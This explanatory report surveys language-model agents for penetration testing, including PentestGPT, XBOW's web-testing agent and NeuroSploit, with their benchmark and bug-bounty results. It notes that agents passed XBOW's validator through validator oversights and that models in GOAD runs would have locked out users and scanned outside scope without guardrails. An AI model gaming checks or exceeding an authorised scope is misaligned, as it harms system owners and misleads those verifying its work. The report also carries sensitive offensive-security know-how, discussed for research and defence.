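# Automating penetration testing and the building of test environments with language-model agents: limits and open problems

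## Penetration tests, cyber ranges and language-model agents

A penetration test is an authorised, bounded attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Companies and public bodies pay for these tests so they can repair the weaknesses before a criminal uses them. The testers work "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to *CHECK penetration testing*, a page by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

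Penetration testing is slow and needs a lot of expertise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that one test a year may be enough for an organisation, given the cost and the danger to running systems. Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate parts of the job with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, counted two papers on the subject from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

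### Scans, tests and attacks

A vulnerability scan is cheaper than a penetration test but much less informative. The scanning program probes the machines on a network, compares their responses with a list of known weaknesses, and reports the matches. Many of those weaknesses have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. NIST warns that scanners often report weaknesses that do not exist, and that they rate each weakness by itself, although several minor ones can add up to a serious one. A penetration tester exploits a weakness to prove it exists, then looks for others to combine with it.

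For example, a scanner may find a text file of account details on a shared drive, but unlike a human tester, it will not try those accounts anywhere else (Happe and Cito, 2025, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*).

A criminal may use the same techniques as a tester, but the tester has permission and must stay within limits. Every test has a scope, which sets out in writing which systems the testers may touch, how, and when. The aims also differ, because a criminal needs only one way in, while a tester must search everything in scope for the client.

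Some exercises resemble a real attack more closely than others. Happe and Cito describe a red-team campaign as one in which testers quietly pursue a single goal without the defenders' knowledge. In an internal network test, testers start inside the company's network, because they assume an attacker will eventually get that far, and look for as many weaknesses as they can. The network very often runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, machines and permissions, and the usual target is the Active Directory account with the highest permissions.

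### The stages of a test

British firms that test government systems follow the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which covers a test from the first meeting to the deletion of the data.

To agree on the scope of a penetration test, the client's risk owners and technical staff meet the leader of the test team and decide which systems to test, against which threats, with which kinds of test and for how long. The client names any critical system the team must leave alone or test only at night. The testing firm has to tell the client that no test is free of risk, and make sure the client can keep operating if something breaks.

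**Reconnaissance.** The testers list the machines on the network and the services that run on each. They may also collect public information, such as employees' names.

**Finding weaknesses.** Testers compare what they have found with vulnerability databases and their own knowledge. According to NIST, manual testing can find new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner misses, but it is much slower.

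**Exploitation.** The testers then use a weakness to show that it is real. This stage is the most dangerous for the client because an attack that works can also bring a system down. NIST says experienced testers can reduce that risk but never remove it. A successful attack often gives the testers a foothold, the first machine or account that an attacker controls inside a network.

**Lateral movement.** From the foothold, the testers move to other machines in the same network, often after gaining higher permissions on the first. From each new machine they can see more of the network, so they go back to reconnaissance. NIST draws this as a loop between attack and discovery. The loop is a large part of why the work is hard to script, because each move depends on what the testers found in the last one.

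For every weakness, NCSC requires the report to list the affected machines, a risk rating that reflects the client's circumstances, and a fix. If the client cannot apply the full fix soon, the report must also offer an alternative. The report begins with a summary for non-technical readers.

**Clean-up.** As far as it can, the firm removes whatever its testers left on the client's systems. It later erases the test data or moves it to secure storage. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) makes the client responsible for checking that the clean-up took place.

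### What goes into a cyber range

Trainees and unproven software need to practise where they can do no harm. The smallest practice environment is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle in which finding a hidden string proves that it was solved. In an earlier interview study by Happe and Cito, professional testers said these puzzles are good training. Several certification exams take the same form, with time limits from eight hours to a week.

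A cyber range is an isolated network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. Its designers first need machines, usually virtual ones, with operating systems, user accounts and files. Some must run vulnerable services, either a particular outdated version of a program or a current version with an insecure setting. Network rules determine which machines can reach each other. Without these rules, an attacker could go straight to the last machine, and the range would not test lateral movement.

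Without background activity, a test network is unrealistic because the attacker's traffic is the only traffic on it. NIST's one-page introduction, *Cyber Ranges*, lists simulated traffic and replicas of web pages, browsers and email among the things a range can include.

The range also needs a goal, such as reading a certain file or taking over an administrator's account, and normally a planted route, meaning a path to compromise that the designers put there on purpose. Finally, it needs a verifier, a component separate from the agent or person under test that checks whether an action or attack succeeded. A verifier can simply compare two strings, but it will then also accept an attacker who obtained the right string by a shortcut the designers never noticed.

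Ranges of any size have usually taken experts weeks or months to build, mostly because the parts depend on one another. An outdated program may fail to install beside a newer one. A wrong network rule can block the planted attack route or open a way around it. Designers find these faults only by walking the whole route themselves, and they have to walk it again after each repair. They also need a way to return every machine to its starting state so that each attempt faces the same network. Few people can administer Windows servers, write web applications and attack both, so the work tends to need a team.

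NIST notes that test systems usually differ from the live systems they stand in for, so testers who work only on a test system can miss vulnerabilities. For the same reason, an agent's score in a cyber range may not reflect how well it would perform against a live system.

### Automation before language models

Scanners automated the search for known weaknesses and left the rest to people. Researchers also tried to automate the planning of attacks. Some used attack graphs, which are computed from a model of the network. Each link in the graph is a step that some weakness makes possible, and a path through it is an attack. Others treated testing as a series of decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to scan again or try to break in. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review these planning methods in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. They find that the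 calculations under uncertainty become unmanageable as the network grows and need probabilities that are hard to obtain for a real network. The path-search methods assumed a fixed network and complete information about it. Emulation tools such as MITRE Caldera carry out sequences of attack techniques so that defenders can see whether they would notice them, but people write or select the attack plan beforehand. Happe and Cito point out that this is deliberate, since the tools are meant to imitate a known group of attackers.

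None of these programs could read an unfamiliar error message and change its approach accordingly.

### The agent loop and the scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action.

*LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version built at MIT around the model then behind ChatGPT. The software prompted the model to choose the next kind of move, then a concrete action, which it ran in a small simulated network. It then prompted the model to summarise the output and assess whether the action had worked, and used that assessment in the next round.

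Much of the engineering dealt with the model's limited memory. The model kept nothing from one request to the next, and a request and its answer together could hold only about 3,000 words. A single scan can return hundreds of lines. The software therefore had to include the relevant history in every request: what the agent had just done, what came back, and what stage the attack had reached.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan. Wang and colleagues divide the work into a planner, which picks the next step, an executor, which turns the step into commands and runs them, and a perceptor, which converts raw output into something the planner can use. Some systems keep the plan as a task tree or to-do list that the model updates as it works, because models that plan only in text tend to forget earlier findings and repeat steps as the attack gets longer.

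Many scaffolds have been designed, but how much they add is not fully settled. Wang and colleagues ran existing systems against 120 vulnerable applications and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.5 model, clearly beat every earlier system built for penetration testing. They then moved the planning out of the model and into a conventional planning program, which raised success rates by more than 20% over Claude Code and cut time and cost by more than half. In late 2025, a good scaffold therefore still helped, but one specialised for penetration testing did not necessarily outperform a general-purpose agent.

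### From a single step to a test for a client

Reports of success in this field make claims of very different strength, and headlines tend to run them together.

The most modest claim is that an agent can do one step of a test, such as exploiting one known weakness on one machine. Ability varies a good deal between steps. In PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark summarised in He and colleagues' survey, models attempted 346 tasks, each taken from one stage of a test. The mean score was 0.41, and the models did worst at deciding what to do next. Puzzle scores can also overstate an agent's ability, because solutions to many puzzles are online and may have been in the model's training data. For CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark, the survey reports 71 cases of memorisation and a 29% drop in success after these were removed.

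The claim that an agent can complete a whole attack in a range is stronger than the claim that it can complete single steps. Errors accumulate over a chain of steps, so an agent that has an 80% chance of completing each step and cannot retry will finish an eight-step chain about one time in six. Real agents can retry, so this estimate is too low, but it shows why a good record on single steps does not carry over to whole attacks. The agent must also keep track of what it found on one machine and see how to use it on another, which no single step requires.

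Even a perfect record in ranges would not show that an agent can deliver a test that a client can rely on. The designers of a range can check an agent's results against the weaknesses they planted, but a client has no such list, so an agent that found one route into its systems may have missed others. This is why NCSC puts so much weight on how the firm conducts the test. Testers must try each agreed threat against each major component and confirm weaknesses wherever possible. A firm that relies heavily on automated tools without interpreting their results fails the standard, and a named team leader is responsible for the team's actions and advice. These duties have no obvious counterpart in a range, where there is no client to advise and no live service to damage.

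So far, the industry has offered assurances about the people in charge of AI-enabled testing. In July 2026 CREST, a body that accredits security testing firms, opened an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing, meant to assure clients that firms use AI, in CREST's words, "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. Simpson (2026), announcing the scheme for CREST, reported that 69% of testing providers already use AI, though only 9% of organisations told CREST they use autonomous, agent-based testing.

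A success rate means little without knowing what the software did and what people did. PentestGPT (2023), for example, planned attacks and proposed commands, but a person had to run them. Wang and colleagues observe that such help is hard to standardise because a skilled helper gets better results from the same system. Happe and Cito compare the human and automated work in several systems. They add that people always choose the target, even for their own prototype, which otherwise runs alone. The human contribution also includes work done before the run, such as building the range and putting any hints in the instructions.

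The definition of success matters just as much. Success may mean capturing a string, passing a number of milestones, or reporting a finding that the owner of a real system accepts. Most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, and He and colleagues argue that such scores cannot distinguish real ability from a good fit with one particular test.

Interpreting a result also requires knowing which models the researchers used, when they used them, and which safeguards were active. A failure in 2023 may reflect a model that could hold only a few pages of text at once, and a later model may succeed with the same scaffold. Safeguards are the provider's refusals, filters and monitoring that limit the model's help with attacks. If researchers worked without them, their result measures what the model can do, and an ordinary customer of the same provider might get much less help.

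## PentestGPT: from adviser to autonomous tester

PentestGPT is an open-source project that applies language models to penetration testing. The name now refers to several quite different programs. The first, described in *PentestGPT* (2023), advised a person who did all the typing. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) reports that "no human sits in the loop" in the current version.

The researchers who built the adviser also studied why it and its rivals failed, and then designed a replacement.

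### The 2023 adviser

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) first measured what chatbots could do without any added software. They took 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub and split the work of hacking them into 182 sub-tasks. Certified testers then carried out instructions from three chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. They followed each instruction exactly, even when they could see it was wrong, and typed the result back into the chatbot.

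GPT-4 did best, taking over five of the 13 machines. The researchers recorded 195 failed trials. The most common cause, recorded 74 times, was that the model lost earlier results once a conversation exceeded its length limit, which was 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the version they describe. The models also focused too much on the latest results, working on one service and neglecting others they had already found. They often wrote faulty commands, some for tools that do not exist.

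PentestGPT addressed these weaknesses by using three separate conversations, modelled on a human team. The reasoning module acted as lead tester and kept a task tree, an indented plain-text list of the tasks tried, their results and the tasks remaining. After each result, the model updated the tree. A check then verified that only the lowest entries had changed, because a change higher up was probably a mistake. The model listed the open tasks, chose the most promising one and passed on only that task.

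The generation module started a new conversation for the task, expanded it into steps and wrote the commands, which the user ran. The parsing module shortened the output before it went back to the lead, so that long scan results would not crowd out the plan. The user could also question the lead's reasoning and correct the tree by hand.

Running on GPT-4, PentestGPT compromised eight of the 13 machines and completed 138 sub-tasks, compared with 87 for GPT-4 alone. It solved neither of the two hard machines. The paper's headline gain of 228.6% is measured against GPT-3.5 alone, so it includes the effect of the better model as well as that of the software. On GPT-3.5, PentestGPT raised the count only from 42 sub-tasks to 50.

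The task tree mattered most. When Deng and colleagues switched off the reasoning module, the count fell to 74, below plain GPT-4. Switching off the parsing module lowered the count much less. On ten newer HackTheBox machines, the full system succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts and solved five machines at least once. All these scores are now dated, as they come from 2023 models with an expert at the keyboard.

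### Adding parts to the adviser

Huang, Dave and colleagues at Virginia Tech later studied which missing parts held such systems back. In *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), they tested PentestGPT and their own reconstructions of two similar systems, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. Plain GPT-4 completed 72.7% of their sub-tasks and PentestGPT only 41.2%, so dividing the work among modules lowered performance.

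They then tried five additions:

- a memory that all modules share
- structured messages between modules
- a gate that blocks needless tool calls
- a planner that revises the plan after a failure
- a monitor that reacts to events on the live network.

PentestGPT gained most from the messages (16.2 percentage points) and the shared memory (13.7), and less from the planner (11.0). The other two systems, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, gained most from the planner (27.1 and 20.3 points, respectively). Without the monitor, every system failed every task that depended on reacting to live traffic.

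For each of the three systems, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Five separate experiments would be unlikely to produce that result for all three. The figures look more like each system's failures divided among five remedies, so they are better read as a rough ranking of weaknesses than as a forecast of what each part would add. The models were also old by 2026 standards.

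### Five systems on the same tasks

Deng, Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (February 2026). They found 28 candidate systems from 2023 to 2025. Ten had a language model at the core, carried out attacks and came with published technical details. The researchers ran five: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which is Happe and Cito's prototype for Active Directory networks. They tested each system with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and counted the best of three attempts.

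The tests used three sets of targets. The easiest set was 104 web puzzles published by XBOW, a company that has its own testing agent. Most of the puzzles take one to three steps. The next set was the 13 machines from the original PentestGPT paper.

The hardest benchmark was GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a practice network that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It has five Windows machines in three domains, each a set of machines and accounts under one administration. The domains belong to two larger groups that trust each other, so a weakness in one group can give an attacker access to the other. The designers planted many weaknesses, such as reused passwords and excessive permissions. A successful attack typically needs five to ten linked steps across several machines. Deng and colleagues consider GOAD the current benchmark most like a real company network, though it has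 no employees to deceive and no deadline.

A better model helped more than a better scaffold. The five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web puzzles with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the weakest system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the strongest with GPT-4o. On GOAD, no system compromised more than two of the five machines with any model.

Deng and colleagues also argue that the differences between systems are disappearing, because much of the engineering since 2023 made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT summarised its results because early models could hold little text at once. Other designers split the work among several agents because one model could not follow a long list of instructions, or supplied tool manuals because the model lacked knowledge of the tools.

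The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. On the web puzzles, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 12 percentage points to nine. The authors report the gap as a share of the lowest score, and by that measure it fell by about half, largely because the lowest score rose. On the 13 machines, they report a narrow range of seven to eight for GPT-5, but this excludes Cochise, which compromised four machines with every model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

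Cochise was built for Active Directory, so its poor results elsewhere are unsurprising. It was also the only system to compromise two machines on GOAD. So general-purpose scaffolds may well be converging, while specialist knowledge remains useful on the networks it was written for.

### Capability gaps and complexity barriers

To find out why the systems failed, two of the researchers read the logs of 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each system. They labelled the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The failures fell into two types.

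In a capability gap, the agent has the right idea but cannot carry it out. It may lack a tool, get a command's syntax wrong or misread the output. Capability gaps made up 42% of failures. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it had been missing, its score on the web puzzles rose from 27% to 38%.

The other 58% were complexity barriers. Here the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run and still failed to find its way through the task. The researchers saw four patterns:

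| Pattern | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Context forgetting | The agent finds a password early on and no longer has it when it is needed | 18% |
| Premature commitment | It pursues one line of attack before looking for easier ones | 16% |
| Exploration-exploitation imbalance | It goes on gathering information and never attacks | 12% |
| Multi-step chain failure | It completes single stages but does not connect them | 12% |

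The most common type of failure depended on task length. Capability gaps accounted for 68% of failures on the short web puzzles, while complexity barriers accounted for 79% on GOAD. This helps explain why a system can do well on puzzles but make almost no progress in a network.

Deng and colleagues trace all four patterns to the agent's inability to judge how hard a task is while working on it. An agent that cannot tell a three-step path from a thirty-step one has no good reason to give up on the longer one. It also cannot tell when it knows enough to attack, or when its conversation has grown too long to be reliable. When they gave the agents estimates of these things, the rate of complexity failures fell from 58% to 27%, while that of capability failures stayed the same.

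That is good evidence that difficulty estimates help, but weaker evidence that the failures have a single cause. Forgetting a password and persisting with a bad idea could have separate causes and still both become rarer once software checks for warning signs.

### The design of PentestGPT v2

The same paper presents PentestGPT v2, in which one agent plans and acts without human help. A layer of ordinary software addresses capability gaps by describing 38 security tools to the model in a fixed format, rejecting malformed commands before they run and turning the tools' output into structured data. The agent can also look up general documentation, but the researchers excluded published solutions to the test machines.

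For complexity barriers, v2 computes a difficulty score for each line of attack. The score is a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the model's estimate of how many steps remain
- how weak the evidence is that the line will work
- how much of the model's context window (the text it can hold at once) is already full
- how often attempts on this line have failed.

The first two measures have more weight than the others. In a pilot, the model's estimates of the number of steps remaining were off by about four on average, but it ranked paths by length fairly well, so v2 uses only the ranking. The context measure is based on a separate trial in which models followed instructions with over 90% accuracy until the context window was 40% full. Accuracy had dropped to 61% by the time the window was 80% full.

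The score steers a search through a tree of possible attacks. The agent gathers more information on difficult branches and attacks on easy ones. For branches in between, the model chooses between the two. Success raises the ratings of the branch and those above it, while failure lowers them. The software abandons a branch that stays difficult after several attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent later finds an account that might unlock it. A newly captured machine becomes the starting point for a new part of the tree.

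In the 2023 system, the task tree was text that the model rewrote on every turn and could corrupt in doing so. In v2, both the tree and the memory are stored outside the model. A database records machines, services, accounts, open sessions and weaknesses, and the software gives the model only the entries relevant to its current step.

### What v2 achieved, and which parts helped

The researchers ran v2 and four of the older systems with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. V2 did best on the 104 web puzzles with Opus 4.5, scoring 91% in the best of three attempts and 89% on average. The best older system reached 61%. V2 also gained control of 12 of the 13 machines, against nine for the best rival, and four of the five GOAD machines, against two. A GOAD run cost about $28.50 and took roughly three hours.

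The older systems ran with their original tools, so part of v2's lead comes from tooling and part from planning. To separate the two, Deng and colleagues started with a bare agent on GPT-5.2 and added one component at a time. Each row below includes the components from all the rows above it.

| Components | Web puzzles | Machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
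| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty scores and tree search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| External memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

In the first row, a model with little more than a command line did about as well as the older systems, each of which had its own architecture. Adding the tool layer gave the largest gain on the web puzzles and none on GOAD, which fits the two failure types well.

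The last two rows are harder to interpret. The researchers added the parts in a fixed order and never removed them one at a time, so the table doesn't show how memory would have performed without tree search. On GOAD, memory and planning each led to one more compromised machine, but with only five machines to compromise, that difference is weak evidence.

Public solutions exist for the 13 machines, so a live competition offers a cleaner test. From May to August 2025 the researchers entered v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a HackTheBox season whose solutions were not published until the season ended. v2 solved ten of 13 new machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top category, "Insane".

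### The Virginia comparison

In September 2026, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared two PentestGPT programs on the same targets (*Big Enough to Break Out*, 2026). They ran the original adviser on university hardware with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and a person typed its commands without making any decisions. The other program was the project's newer autonomous agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

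The autonomous agent is a different program from v2 and lacks its tree search. One model role, the supervisor, chooses a single task, and another, the executor, carries it out. Conventional code checks that each claimed finding matches real tool output and stores the finding in a database.

The targets were three old, well-documented practice machines: Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll. The adviser solved Metasploitable 2 in all five attempts. It stalled on Bob after seven of 14 sub-tasks, and on Tr0ll after nine of 14 in one attempt and seven in the other. The autonomous agent solved each machine in all three of its baseline attempts.

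Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which change made the difference, because the model, scaffold and degree of autonomy all changed together. They emphasise instead that the weaker system got halfway through machines it could not solve, using a model with no provider to refuse its requests. By contrast, Anthropic's safeguards interrupted some early runs of the autonomous agent until the group obtained approved access, and the group excluded those runs from its results.

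The researchers then tested the common explanation that agents stall because they lose track of earlier findings. The supervisor receives only a selection from the database, so old results can be left out. According to PentestGPT's own documentation, this is the main performance problem the project has demonstrated. The Virginia group gave both programs notes on everything already examined.

The notes did not help. On Bob, the autonomous agent needed an average of 9.3 decisions without them and 9.0 with them, at the same cost of about $6. On Tr0ll, the average fell from 9.0 to 6.3, but the researchers do not attribute this drop to the notes, because the agent had not been repeating any work that the notes could have saved. They tested the adviser with notes on Metasploitable 2 only, where the model's thinking time per round nearly tripled without improving the results.

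### Was planning the limit?

The Virginia group concludes that its agents were held back by planning, not memory. It bases this partly on the adviser's three stalled runs. In each, the agent already had the information it needed but kept varying an approach that was not working. In one run, the agent also forgot an analysis it had done and repeated it, but it finally stalled because it misread later evidence.

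Better evidence comes from three extra runs on Enigma, a longer HackTheBox target, with Claude Opus 5 and without the added notes. The autonomous agent used up its budget each time and never gained a foothold. It spent nearly all of its 56 to 59 tasks per run on listing and testing services. It made no exploit attempts in two of the runs and four in the third. It never repeated an objective, but it kept investigating narrower questions about the same two services.

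This matches one of the patterns Deng and colleagues describe, in which the agent explores but never attacks. The adviser's stalls match another, premature commitment. Two groups using different models and software therefore found similar planning failures, and the Enigma runs suggest that such failures persist in a much stronger model.

The two studies agree less about memory than the Virginia conclusion implies. Context forgetting was the most common pattern in the 200 failed runs, and with external memory v2 took a fourth machine on GOAD. The Virginia experiment does not contradict this. Its autonomous agent already stored its findings in a database, so the notes were a second memory, and the runs on the three machines were too short for anything important to drop out of the agent's context. The researchers did not turn the notes on for Enigma, where forgetting might have mattered, but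 they recommend doing so next.

Deng's diagnosis therefore holds up, with planning as the larger part of the problem and memory as a requirement for long attacks. The Virginia data are too limited to rank planning and memory in general, because they cover only four targets, with one to five runs in each condition, and include no case in which only the model changed. They also don't test Deng's more specific claim that agents need difficulty estimates. Running v2's search on Enigma would test that claim directly, since v2 is designed to detect when it has gathered enough information and should attack.

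### How distant is full autonomy?

Deng and colleagues write that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant". They name three obstacles: attacks that nobody has documented, defenders who set traps for the agent, and campaigns that last for weeks.

They have some evidence for the first obstacle. v2 failed on only one of the 13 machines, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent recognised the service, failed three times and dropped that line of attack, as it was designed to do. A difficulty score cannot distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea. On GOAD, however, v2 missed the fifth machine because it ran out of tokens after identifying a route. They argue for the other two obstacles without experimental evidence, because none of the three benchmarks has an active defender or lasts for weeks.

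The paper also suggests, much more optimistically, that v2 may be ready for "typical enterprise targets", based on the competition results. The results do not support that either, because every competition machine is built to have a way in and, as the paper acknowledges, a real system may have none.

Eight months later, NeuroSploit, an open-source scaffold running Claude Opus 4.8, compromised all three GOAD domains in 134 minutes without human intervention, according to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026). This included the part of the network that v2 had failed to capture, so at least one of v2's limits was temporary.

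The agent relied on a lot of human preparation, though. NeuroSploit has 22 specialised agents for Active Directory, each a written document with methods and decision points, and seven playbooks for multi-stage attacks. These cover the kinds of weakness that GOAD's designers planted. The agent also began with a valid user account, as testers often do in an internal test. Without the scaffold, models with the same account and tools covered only 21% to 54% of the attack paths and reported 3.2 times as many false findings. Dos Santos tested his own tool on a public lab network, and the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a network with weaknesses that its playbooks do not cover.

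In October 2026, expert knowledge written into the software still made a large difference on Active Directory with current models, as Cochise's expert knowledge had with older models. This weakens the idea that scaffolds are losing their value.

Agents can already test practice networks of this size autonomously, in the sense that nobody chooses the next step or types the commands. Delivering a test to a client without supervision also requires models that avoid disruption and stay within scope. During the GOAD runs, the models would have locked users out of their accounts and scanned outside the agreed scope if NeuroSploit's guardrails had not stopped them.

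The autonomous PentestGPT agent has fewer controls of this kind. Both of its model roles have full access to the machine they run on, so PentestGPT's documentation limits supported use to isolated, disposable environments that contain only authorised targets. The software can confirm that a finding quotes real tool output, but not that the output proves the finding. Except for puzzles, that second check requires a verifier written for the purpose. An older PentestGPT program writes a report at the end of its run, but structured findings and report writing are still listed as future work for the newer agent.

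## XBOW: automated testing of web applications

The company XBOW sells an autonomous agent that tests web applications, the programs behind websites and online services. In 2025 the agent reached first place on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for a bounty. XBOW also commissioned the 104 web puzzles on which PentestGPT v2 scored 91%.

### The 104 tasks

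XBOW hired several penetration-testing firms to write the puzzles. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that the firms received a list of vulnerability types to cover and designed the rest themselves. Each puzzle is a small, isolated web application with a hidden string that an attacker can reach only by exploiting a flaw.

*XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (De Moor, 2024) reported the first results. De Moor, the company's founder, gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many of 104 puzzles as they could. The most experienced tester solved 85% and the runner-up 59%. XBOW's agent also solved 85%, in 28 minutes and without help. It did better than all five testers on the easy and medium puzzles, but the most experienced tester did better on the hard ones. The testers had about 23 minutes per puzzle, so the contest rewarded speed as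 well as skill.

Web puzzles suit language models for several reasons. Attacking a web application mostly means sending a request, reading the response and adjusting the next request, which is ordinary programming work. The application usually responds at once, so a wrong guess wastes little time. The puzzles are also short, and finding the hidden string proves that the attack succeeded. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) adds that much of the work is pattern-matching. Applications built with the same framework often have the same weaknesses, and the web has many step-by-step accounts of how people exploited them.

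### Checking findings without a hidden string

A live website has no hidden string, so XBOW needed another way to separate real flaws from false alarms. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk by an XBOW researcher, explains why this is hard. If a test is 99% accurate and one in 10,000 of the things it examines is flawed, then in 10,000 checks it will probably catch the one flaw but also flag about 100 things that are fine. A flagged item then has only about a 1% chance of being a real flaw. Asking a model whether a vulnerability was real produced far too many false alarms.

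XBOW requires the agent to supply evidence for its findings, which a separate program called a validator checks. If XBOW controls the target, it can plant random strings in places an outsider should not reach, and an agent that returns one has found a way in. On other people's websites, the validator has to reproduce the attack. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs.

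Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases in which an agent passed the cross-site scripting check without finding a real flaw, each time because of an oversight in the validator. Checks that use planted strings are harder to cheat because the agent cannot guess the strings. If a validator demands stronger evidence, it will reject more real flaws along with the false ones.

In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor put XBOW's false-positive rate at between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. In *Aikido vs. XBOW*, Carettoni and Trummer of the security consultancy Doyensec compared the two companies' commercial agents and verified every finding by hand. Aikido, which commissioned the comparison, reports a false-positive rate of 3% for XBOW and 4% for its own product.

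Using a second model to check findings can work much less well. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team whose agent reported findings that were about 80% false positives. When the team added another agent to disprove the findings, the rate fell only to about 60%.

A low false-positive rate does not measure how many flaws a tool misses. In the Doyensec comparison, which covered two applications, XBOW found 31 real vulnerabilities and Aikido's agent found 49, so XBOW missed at least 18. XBOW acknowledges the general problem. Ciccone (2026) writes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that models give up easily and may stop searching after one promising result. XBOW's current design uses coordinator agents to track what remains to be tested and assign the work to many short-lived agents.

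### The HackerOne campaign

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company tried its agent on real targets in 2025. The agent looked for flaws without human input, but staff built software to pick promising targets and sorted through each company's testing rules partly by hand. One company removed XBOW from its programme because the programme did not allow automatic scanners.

XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The company does not say how many findings the team rejected, so its results show only what the agent, the validators and the reviewers achieved together.

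By June 2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged: acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative: no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Of the 886 reports that had a decision, the companies had resolved or triaged 433, or 49%. These figures do not support XBOW's claim that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Many duplicates were probably real flaws that someone else had reported first. Many of the reports marked informative concerned kinds of flaw that the company's rules excluded, which is partly a failure to follow the scope.

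### What the ranking measures

HackerOne ranks people by reputation points. According to its documentation, a triaged or resolved report earns seven points, an informative one earns nothing, and one marked not applicable loses five unless the sender withdraws it. Under the scheme in HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the company's usual payments. The national rankings include only hackers who opt in.

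A high rank therefore shows that XBOW could produce many useful reports about real systems. This is better evidence than a score on puzzles, because the systems' owners judged the reports. But many modest findings can earn as high a rank as a few serious ones. About two-thirds of the XBOW vulnerabilities that companies rated in a 90-day period were medium or low severity. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW did well on volume but not yet on business impact.

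The ranking also leaves out the cost of the work and the number of people behind it. De Moor said the bounties had not covered the cost of running the agent. HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals in its rankings, partly because people objected to comparing a funded company with a single hacker. XBOW later led the global ranking as well. Waisman (2025) then announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would concentrate on testing customers' software before release.

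### Why permissions and business logic are harder

A validator needs a definition of what proves a flaw exists, and for some flaws that depends on what the application's owner intended. When a website shows a user an invoice, the response looks the same whether the site is working properly or exposing another customer's data. Business-logic flaws raise a similar problem because each request can be valid by itself, as when a shop lets customers use a discount code twice.

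In 2025 XBOW's staff dealt with some of these cases by planting strings by hand in places such as other users' private profiles. This works only for flaws that expose information. Dolan-Gavitt also warns that some applications deliberately offer access that would be a serious flaw elsewhere, such as home storage systems that let users read any file on the server.

*Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"* (Muñoz, 2026) describes XBOW's later approach to permission flaws. At first, a model listed the arguments for and against each finding and then judged it. This worked better than the developers expected, but the model had no information about how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW now has agents log in as different kinds of user, browse normally and record what each kind can do. The validator compares each suspected flaw with those records.

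Muñoz reports fewer false positives but gives no figures. If an application already shows ordinary users too much, an agent may record that as normal and miss the flaw. In XBOW's own material, Ciccone writes that most of its checks give a fixed yes or no, while complex business-logic findings depend on a model of the application that the system generates itself.

### Do hand-built designs beat general-purpose agents?

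In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in May 2026 on 30 of XBOW's puzzles, covering 14 types of vulnerability. They first solved all 30 themselves so they could see where the agents went wrong.

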